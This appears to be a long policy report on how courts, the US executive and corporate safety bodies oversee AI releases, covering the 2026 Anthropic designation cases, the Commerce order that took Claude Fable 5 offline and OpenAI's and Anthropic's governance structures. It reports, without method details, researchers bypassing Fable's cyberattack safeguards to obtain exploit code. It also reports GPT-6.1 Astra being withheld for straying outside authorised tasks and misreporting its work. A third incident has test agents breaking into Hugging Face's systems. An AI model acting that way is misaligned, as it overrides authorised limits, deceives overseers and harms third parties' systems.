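Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the full court is willing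 to step in, but estimating how likely it is to do so again also requires knowing how many similar requests it turned down. In California, the government appealed against the preliminary injunction in April, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief, but National Law Review found no further action after the permanent injunction.

### What a court can order

A court that finds an agency's order unlawful can cancel it or leave it in force while the agency reconsiders it. Federal judges in California weigh how serious the agency's mistakes were against the disruption that cancelling the order would cause. Their appeals court once left a faulty decision in place because cancelling it might have led to blackouts. Lin cancelled the designation because the government had acted outside the statute and could not point to any harm from the five months her preliminary injunction had already blocked it.

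Companies can therefore win a case and still remain under the restriction. The D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in the department's decision to designate the sensor maker Hesai a Chinese military company, but only sent the decision back. In August 2026, an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026) gave the drone maker DJI a partial victory over a similar designation and sent the case back for further proceedings.

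An injunction orders the government to do something or to stop doing it. The claimant must show that money cannot repair its injury and that ordinary legal remedies would be inadequate. The court then weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Lin granted a permanent injunction because cancelling the designation would not have stopped agencies from carrying out the president's instruction. Her order does not require anyone to buy Claude, and the department can still end its contracts lawfully.

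A court can usually veto an agency's decision but not replace it, and the veto often only delays the decision. If the regulator suspended Tern without considering the hospitals, and a court cancelled the order for that reason, the regulator could consider them and issue the same order again. If the court instead ruled that the statute gave the regulator no power to issue the order, the regulator could reissue it only if a higher court reversed the ruling or the legislature changed the statute.

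Interim rulings matter most for a technology that changes quickly. Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took 171 days, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 even on an expedited schedule. In an emergency, a court can issue a temporary order within days, but on very little evidence.

### When the regulator does nothing

Northmere's regulator has decided in writing not to use its power over Tern. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) would make it hard to get a court to overturn that decision. In that case, prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, because agencies have to choose how to use limited staff and money. A challenger can overcome the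 presumption if the statute specifies when the agency must act. A law requiring suspension above a stated test score would meet that condition, but one under which the regulator "may" suspend a risky release would not.

Courts are more willing to review a refusal to make a general rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let the state challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and held five to four that the agency had to base its reasons on the statute. But campaigners had asked for the rule in 1999, and the agency did not formally find that the gases endangered the public until 2009.

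A company can usually challenge an order to withhold its model, but the people the model endangers can seldom challenge the failure to issue one. Under present US law, courts will therefore remove restrictions on AI releases more often than they impose them.

Court review may still improve decisions. In the earlier illustration, a single reviewer's veto was worthwhile only if a dangerous release did about 40 times as much harm as a false block. Suppose that reviewer is a regulator, and a court lifts a tenth of its orders against dangerous systems and half of those against safe ones. The required ratio falls to 22. If the court lifts both kinds equally often, the ratio stays at 40 and the regulator blocks fewer systems of both kinds. Under *State Farm*, courts test the quality of an agency's explanation, so the benefit depends on whether officials explain their mistaken orders worse than their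 correct ones. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI.

The asymmetry is weaker where the state has already restricted or approved something. In *State Farm*, an insurance company successfully challenged the withdrawal of a safety rule, because withdrawing a rule counts as an action. Approvals also count as actions. In 2007, a federal judge set aside the US Department of Agriculture's decision to let farmers freely plant a genetically modified alfalfa, because the department had not completed a full environmental study. He also banned almost all further planting. The Supreme Court lifted that ban in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) because it went further than necessary, but the approval remained cancelled until the department issued a new one in 2011. If AI companies needed a permit for each release, opponents could challenge the permits in the same way, provided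 they could show that the release was likely to harm them.

### Courts in the European Union

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets EU courts annul acts of EU institutions and agencies. The grounds are lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the treaties or of rules made under them, and misuse of powers. Governments and the main EU institutions can sue without showing that an act affects them. A company can challenge a decision addressed to it, but other private parties generally have to show that the act concerns them directly and individually. Since *Plaumann* (1963), "individually" has meant that the act affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. A developer could challenge a European Commission order to withdraw its model, but a patient who feared the model could hardly challenge a decision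 not to act against it. Challenges must be brought within two months, and the act stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

On complex technical questions, EU judges look for a manifest error and check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, complete and capable of supporting the conclusion, but they do not substitute their own view. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld a ban on feeding animals an antibiotic that might have made human infections harder to treat, although the EU's scientific advisers had seen no immediate risk. It held that the authorities could act before they had proof, but not on mere conjecture. They could also depart from expert advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable weight. By that standard, being unable to rule out a danger from Tern would not justify a suspension on its own. The known way around the filter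 would make the case for suspension considerably stronger.

Judges sometimes find technical errors. In 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. When the expert committee calculated how much of the lungs the particles would fill, it had not properly allowed for their clumping together. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

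### Suits against companies

Courts can also act against a company directly if someone shows that it has broken a contract, made a defective product, been negligent or violated some other right. The four-part test that Lin used for her permanent injunction comes from a patent dispute between two companies, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006).

To stop a launch in advance, however, the claimant usually has to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, as the Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Even the two evaluators who want to delay Tern say only that it *may* give attackers serious help. The patient would also have to persuade the court that Northmere owed her a duty to prevent strangers from misusing its product. A rival whose patent Tern infringed might have a better chance of stopping the launch.

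Private suits therefore only partly offset the asymmetry. They mostly compensate people after they have been harmed, or protect rights that the law has already defined. Legislators could give courts a specific power to stop dangerous releases, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

### Independence, technical knowledge and secrecy

Federal judges serve for life and earn nothing from a launch or a delay, so they can rule against a company or a president with little risk to themselves. They also have to publish their reasons. Preparing to defend a decision in court can expose its weaknesses. In March, Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. His next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the government's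 lawyers also conceded that the designation under the statute at issue in Lin's court did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

Judges depend on the two sides for technical knowledge. The government's file did not explain how Claude worked on military systems, so Lin consulted a statement by an Anthropic executive, although she said her conclusion did not depend on it. The administrative-law blog Notice & Comment reported that the judges at the Washington hearing asked whether the "black box" nature of the technology justified the designation. Lin thought the black-box problem was no reason to single out Anthropic, since other models share it. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that uncertainty about how Claude would behave supported the department's position. Neither court had an independent test of the model. Such a test might have narrowed the dispute over how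 reliably Claude followed instructions.

Judges can be even more cautious when the government makes claims about national security. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin could dismiss the suggestion that secrecy had prevented the department from warning Anthropic, because the government had filed its entire record in public. Secrecy will often be harder to handle in cases about dangerous abilities. A full public explanation of why Tern should wait would reveal how to get around its filter, so a court would have to keep part of the evidence, and perhaps part of its reasoning, secret.

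## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's decision to deploy an AI model that was already in public use. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone in response. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

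### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

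On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of it. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

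The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not US citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that day. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials were recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, lost access while still evaluating the two models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

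Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, including their foreign employees. Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for users the government had approved. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again from 1 July.

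Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Some of this continued existing arrangements. But the company was negotiating while it could not sell its best product, which gave the department the same kind of bargaining power that a safety board with a veto would have.

### How serious the problem was

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials learned of the researchers' report, and the two sides have described its importance very differently.

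*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the discovery enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a last resort.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. By 30 June it had tested other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

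These tests are the most specific evidence that either side has made public. But Anthropic ran them itself and wanted Fable back on sale. They also cover only the examples in Amazon's report, and a determined attacker might have got more out of the same method. The government published no evidence for its more alarming account while the order was in force.

Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says that nobody in government raised this. If the report is true, it would explain why the order applied to foreigners, which is otherwise odd because an American criminal could exploit the weakness just as well. The simpler explanation is that export law was the law officials had available, and it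 applies only to foreigners.

Hoefer distinguishes two tests for deciding when to control a model. A government can ask how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic relied on the first test, like the four evaluators who would release Tern. Restricting one of several equally capable models burdens its customers considerably while barely hindering attackers. The argument for the second test is that nobody can recall an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. If Anthropic's results are right, though, the second test would also have applied to GPT-5.5 and several other models, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities.

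The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also stops harmless requests from programmers more often. On the government's account, the extra blocking is justified because the classifier closes a dangerous gap, while on Anthropic's, the public got a slightly worse product and very little extra safety.

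### Why lawyers doubted that this was an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict what US companies send abroad. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation.

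The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a specific group of countries, including Russia and China. He did not explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind, or why the order also applied to nationals of other countries, such as Canada. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies.

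A harder problem for the department was that Anthropic had not obviously exported anything. Users send requests and receive answers, but the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, stay on the company's servers. The regulations count the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard essay argues that using Fable releases neither, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The department had said in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

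The department could answer that foreigners might "distil" the model by training a copy on its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Skilled people can do this with considerable effort, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. The comparison is a good reply, although distilling a model may prove easier than reconstructing a large program.

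Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon could be an export. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

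That uncertainty affects how much deference the order deserves, as well as whether it was lawful. A regulator that applies a limit set by legislators can claim some of their authority. Congress had given the department broad powers over exports but had not clearly decided that officials could switch off an online service.

### What a court could have reviewed

The export statute removes most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency. Its procedural section exempts the department's functions under the act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, with exceptions in two other provisions, according to the text published by govinfo, the government's publishing service. The requirements that don't apply include the duty to consult the public before making a rule, the rules for formal hearings, and the entire chapter on judicial review.

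A challenger therefore could not use the *State Farm* test to argue that Lutnick had failed to explain his decision, which would probably have been the easiest fault to prove. The Supreme Court also based *Loper Bright* on the excluded chapter, so it is unclear whether judges would have interpreted the export statute as independently as they now interpret other statutes.

Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington heard a claim that officials had exceeded their powers under an earlier export law, even though that law restricted judicial review. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but it could have argued in court that using Fable was not an export, or that the government was punishing it again. It was already arguing in its suits over the supply-chain designation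 that the government had punished it.

In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, urged Congress to repeal the equivalent of this exemption in the export law of the time. It thought ordinary judicial review was generally appropriate for exports, provided that Congress limited the burden on foreign policy and national security. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 act.

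One customer, a Californian legal software company called Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, who had lost access to the models they relied on. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek a preliminary ruling in the meantime. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had dropped the case after the department lifted the order.

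A faster court would probably have made little difference. Judge Lin took 17 days to issue her first ruling on the supply-chain designation. At that pace, Legion would have had a ruling on 10 July, nine days after Fable returned. If Anthropic had sued on the evening the letter arrived, it would have had one on 29 June, two days before Fable returned. A short order can therefore end before a judge examines it, and the department can issue another without knowing whether the last one was lawful.

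### The five questions

The five questions for any veto apply to an official's order too.

| Question | What became public | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Amazon's report on Fable | The level of danger that leads to an order, and why other models escaped one |
| What evidence does the body see? | Amazon's report and, later, tests of the safeguards | The officials' own assessment, and any secret intelligence |
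| What standard does it apply? | Nothing | How strong the evidence must be, and whether other models' abilities count |
| What does its decision do? | It required a licence for foreigners, which in practice shut both models down worldwide | How far officials expected this effect |
| Who can reverse it, and how quickly? | The department lifted the order in two steps, after 14 and 18 days | What Anthropic had to do first, and any deadline for deciding |

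The lack of a standard does the most harm. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department lifted the order because the new classifier made Fable safe enough or because Fable had been safe enough without it, and other developers cannot tell what would get their own models withdrawn.

### OpenAI's delayed launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

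The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The center is a longstanding opponent of President Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that a supposedly voluntary programme had become compulsory approval. The evidence for this is circumstantial. OpenAI had seen a rival lose its best product two weeks earlier, so it had good reason to cooperate whether or not anybody threatened it.

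A request is even harder to challenge in court than an "is informed" letter. The government had not ordered OpenAI to do anything, so there was no final decision with legal consequences for a judge to review. Another article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop the administration from requiring permits for AI models without authority from Congress. But courts can act only if somebody sues, and a company that hopes for approval within days has little reason to.

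### Executive Order 14409

The programme began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government.

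The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue just because officials took more than 30 days.

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework for this programme on time. It discussed the framework with companies the next day but would not publish it. The order classifies the test and the threshold, but the framework is unclassified. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official explained that the White House would not share something with everyone merely because it was unclassified. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and the White House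 does not appear to have released it by December 2026.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the consultant Michelle De Mooy writes that developers and customers still need to know what happens if the 30 days run out, how officials choose the trusted partners, and how a developer can contest a decision. She estimates that about 100 organisations had early access in August. A firm without access may fall behind a competitor that has it, without learning why. Critics also fear that a president could favour friendly companies, and secrecy makes that hard to disprove.

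### The defence of a fast and secret power

Officials who learn of a serious weakness in a public model may have only days to act. Suppose they saw a 5 per cent chance on 12 June that Sacks's account was right and that a shutdown would prevent all the resulting harm. The shutdown was then worthwhile if that harm would have been more than 19 times as great as the harm from an unnecessary shutdown. A cyberattack on hospitals or power grids could easily be that bad, so the first decision may have been sensible even if Anthropic was right about the facts.

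There are also good arguments for secrecy. A full explanation could have taught attackers how to get around Fable's safeguards, and disclosing intelligence about a foreign group could expose the source. Even the critics accept part of the government's case. The Center for American Progress says that the executive may need temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and open process.

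But the case for speed weakens the longer an order lasts. By the second week, officials had time to write down their reasons, give Anthropic the evidence and let a judge see both in private. There is a case for keeping the method of attack and the source of any intelligence secret, but Lutnick could have stated the standard he was applying without revealing either. De Mooy points out that the US government has long published the encryption strengths and computing speeds that trigger export controls, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

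Developers can design models to fall just below a published threshold. De Mooy makes this objection to thresholds based on the computing power used in training, which companies can get around by improving a model after training. She would use any such threshold only to decide which models officials test for dangerous abilities. She would also let a release go ahead when the review period ends, unless the government identifies a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. Under that rule, officials could still act within hours, but they could not extend a restriction by saying nothing.

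## Safety boards and trusts set up by AI companies

The order against Fable came from outside Anthropic, but AI companies have also created their own bodies to oversee releases, with powers that rest on corporate charters, contracts and promises. The two that matter most for deployment decisions are OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Meta's Oversight Board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI releases, but its decisions bind Meta, and some of its members want AI companies to copy it.

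| Question | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Company actions on safety and security | The trustees' wish to elect or remove directors | An appeal by a user or a referral by Meta, if the board takes the case |
| What evidence does it see? | Its chair sees what the company's directors see | Risk Reports and the internal criticism of them | Meta's account of the case, the user's statement and outside comments |
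| What standard does it apply? | OpenAI's mission alone | A balance between profit and public benefit | Meta's own rules and international human rights law |
| What does its decision do? | It can require safeguards or halt a release | It changes who sits on the board of directors | It restores or removes a post |
| Who can reverse it? | OpenAI has published no procedure for lifting a halt | Large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust's powers | Nobody, unless obeying would break the law |

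### OpenAI's committee and its approval right

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company that sells ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI signed a memorandum setting out California's conditions (California Attorney General, 2025).

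After OpenAI's internal advisers recommend safeguards, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board and is not part of this process. Under the memorandum, it can require safeguards, including a halt to the release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee therefore doesn't have to show that management misread a test or broke a rule. If Northmere had such a committee, it could agree with the two dissenting evaluators and hold Tern for six weeks, whatever the other four thought.

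The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. That sounds more like a power to permit than a power to block, which matters when a committee is slow or short of staff, because a company that needs permission has to wait for it. The contract would settle which power the committee has, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that outsiders don't know which decisions OpenAI counts as concerning safety and security.

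On those decisions, the company's directors and the committee may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This removes one bad reason for a launch, but they could still disagree about what serves the mission. For example, if one director wanted hospitals to have Tern now and another feared attacks on those hospitals, both could claim to be serving humanity.

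The memorandum between OpenAI and the attorney general gives the committee's power a firmer legal basis than a voluntary policy would. Neither party can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. But the agreement covers only the two parties, so an outsider, such as a hospital patient, would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

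### How separate the committee is from the company

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but he may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. According to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report, every other foundation director was also a company director when the report was prepared. Any other committee member might therefore have to judge for the foundation a launch they had already supported as a company director. OpenAI addresses this with annual training on the duties owed to each board.

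The Delaware Department of Justice gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so the appointment appears to meet the condition about a month before the deadline. Two other recent appointees sit on both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI features on its website as a customer.

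The foundation also has money at stake, because it owns 26 per cent of the company and plans to pay for its charitable work from that holding, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion. A long delay to an important model could reduce the amount it can give away. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for directors who serve on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Their duty to consider only the mission forbids them to act on the prospect of profit, but nobody outside the boards can check whether they do.

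The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff of their own. If they have none, the foundation may be able to get staff for them from the company. The memorandum requires the company to supply the people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the foundation's board decide if the two disagree about how much that is.

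### Whether the committee stopped anything in 2026

In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee. The best evidence of how active it has been is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, that its requests for more data had also held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. These delays worked as suspensive vetoes, but the public doesn't know which models they affected, how long they lasted or what worried the committee.

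OpenAI's better-known pauses seem to have come from management. In August 2026 the company paused some training and testing because its next model, Astra, was approaching what OpenAI calls a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. At the end of September it gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what work it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral". Neither account mentions the committee. An essay in Just Security complains that the committee's decisions are not public, so it may have pressed for this decision in private.

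Jackson approved of the result but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making the choice. Some users had already promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and rivals had a strong incentive to release their own. His concern is mainly about the next decision, when OpenAI or a competitor may choose differently. Management already wanted to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, so no veto was needed, and the shelving shows little about the committee. A launch that Altman wanted and the committee refused would be a better test. The two formal delays may have been such cases, but it is impossible to tell without the details.

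In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes earlier warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later, after a repair.

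The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, so it could have intervened in June if it had known. A board that reviewed models only just before public launch would have acted too late. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

### Anthropic's trust and its four directors

Anthropic's trust works by electing company directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees can do this because they hold a special class of shares, Class T. The trust should have five members with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design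 was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Public investors have the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy. A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders who agree can therefore choose three of the seven directors, and the trust chooses the other four.

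The power to choose directors is not a power to veto a release. Suppose Northmere had a trust like this, and the trustees objected to Tern ten days before its release. They could advise the board, but the four directors they had chosen would be free to ignore them. They could then remove those directors, find others who opposed the launch and hope that the new majority met in time to instruct the chief executive. That might just be possible in ten days, but it would mean replacing most of a listed company's board over one product. The trust could not dismiss the chief executive instead. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that its trust cannot remove any employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus.

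Anthropic's founding statement on the trust, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, expected the board to make the important decisions and the trust to stay out of day-to-day business. It did not promise the trust a veto. The trust would matter because the directors it chose would owe it their seats, which would give them a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. This influence could be considerable but would leave little evidence. The trust must approve something about a release only under the scaling policy's rule on Risk Reports that rely heavily on the danger from rivals' systems, and that rule is voluntary.

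Anthropic's directors may also lawfully count a launch's profits in its favour, because they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit. OpenAI's directors may not do this when they decide safety questions.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules because a single holder, the trust, controls its board. This status exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

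Stockholders can take the trust's powers away. The founding statement describes "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic reasonably argued that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting, but the provisions also let stockholders remove a check that might reduce their profits.

### Two bodies that collapsed

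On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year to discuss issues such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

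Google's council could only give advice, so its failure had nothing to do with the use of power. Google had chosen the members itself and had not persuaded its staff that the choice was fair. Companies had little research to guide them, and some years later Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* still found only limited work on the practical side of designing such boards.

OpenAI's board had as much formal power as a board can have. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a campaign for his return by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned valuable equity. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed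 him left.

An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concern about a product's safety. No release was at stake, so the episode does not prove, as people often claim, that safety boards cannot withstand commercial pressure. It does show that employees and investors can defeat a board's legal power if they are willing to leave together.

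They would have less reason to do that over a six-week delay. Hamilton expected officials to use a limited veto more readily than an absolute one, and the two cases at OpenAI fit his view fairly well. The attempt to remove the chief executive nearly destroyed the company, while Kolter says his committee met no resistance when it asked for two delays. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's trust is poorly suited to stopping a release, because it can enforce its view only by replacing directors. Anthropic's general counsel assured clients in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at his company, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, disagreed.

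### What binds Meta and what does not

Meta, then called Facebook, launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post. A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to take a case, and Meta can also refer cases. The board normally has 90 days to decide, or at most 30 if it expedites the case. Meta must carry out the ruling on that post. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

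In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Meta can't punish the board for a ruling by withdrawing those sums, but the trust will eventually need more, so the board's long-term future still depends on Meta.

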